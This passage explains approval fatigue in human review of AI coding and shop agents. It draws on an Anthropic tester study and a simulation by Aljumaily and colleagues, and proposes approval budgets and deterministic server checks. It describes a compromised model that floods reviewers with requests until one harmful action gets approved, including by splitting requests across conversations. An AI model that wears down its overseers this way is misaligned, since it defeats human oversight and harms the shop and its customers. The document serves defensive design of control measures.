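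Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee handling the shop's money. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. But neither point explains why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

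One remedy is to ask less often. When Anthropic added a sandbox in which Claude Code could run most commands without asking, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. People may also judge larger decisions more carefully. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans and 3% of individual permission requests, though they presumably rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

### An approval budget

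Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a compromised model that keeps asking for approval. Their simulated reviewer starts with a 90% chance of catching a harmful call. Each request lowers that chance by 7% of its current value, so it falls to about 44% after ten requests. A heavy workload lowers it further.

Without a deterministic monitor, the model carried out a severe action in every simulated attack. Even when the reviewer never tired and caught 90% of harmful calls, the model succeeded in 92.6% of attacks.

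Aljumaily and colleagues then gave each task an approval budget. Once the model had used it up, the software automatically refused every further request:

| Requests per task | Attacks with a severe action | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

The formula for repeated attacks on a filter explains why the budget has to be so small. If a reviewer independently misses 10% of harmful requests, the chance of at least one wrong approval is:

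- after 3 requests: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%
- after 20 requests: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The assumed 90% may be optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers miss that many, even a budget of one request would give little protection.

The shop also has to decide what the budget covers. If each conversation gets three requests, an attacker can open seven conversations and make 21. A daily budget per customer prevents this, unless the attacker has several accounts. A request that someone closes without deciding should also count toward the budget, or the agent could keep asking until somebody clicks "approve" to make it stop.

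No severe action got past Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor, with or without a reviewer. Requiring approval only for the most dangerous tools made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked every harmful call to them. Reviews reduced the remaining harm when they also covered permitted actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text.

The shop's server should therefore refuse a $500 refund for an $18.50 mug without employee review. Employees should focus on what the server can't check, such as whether the customer's photo shows a broken mug.
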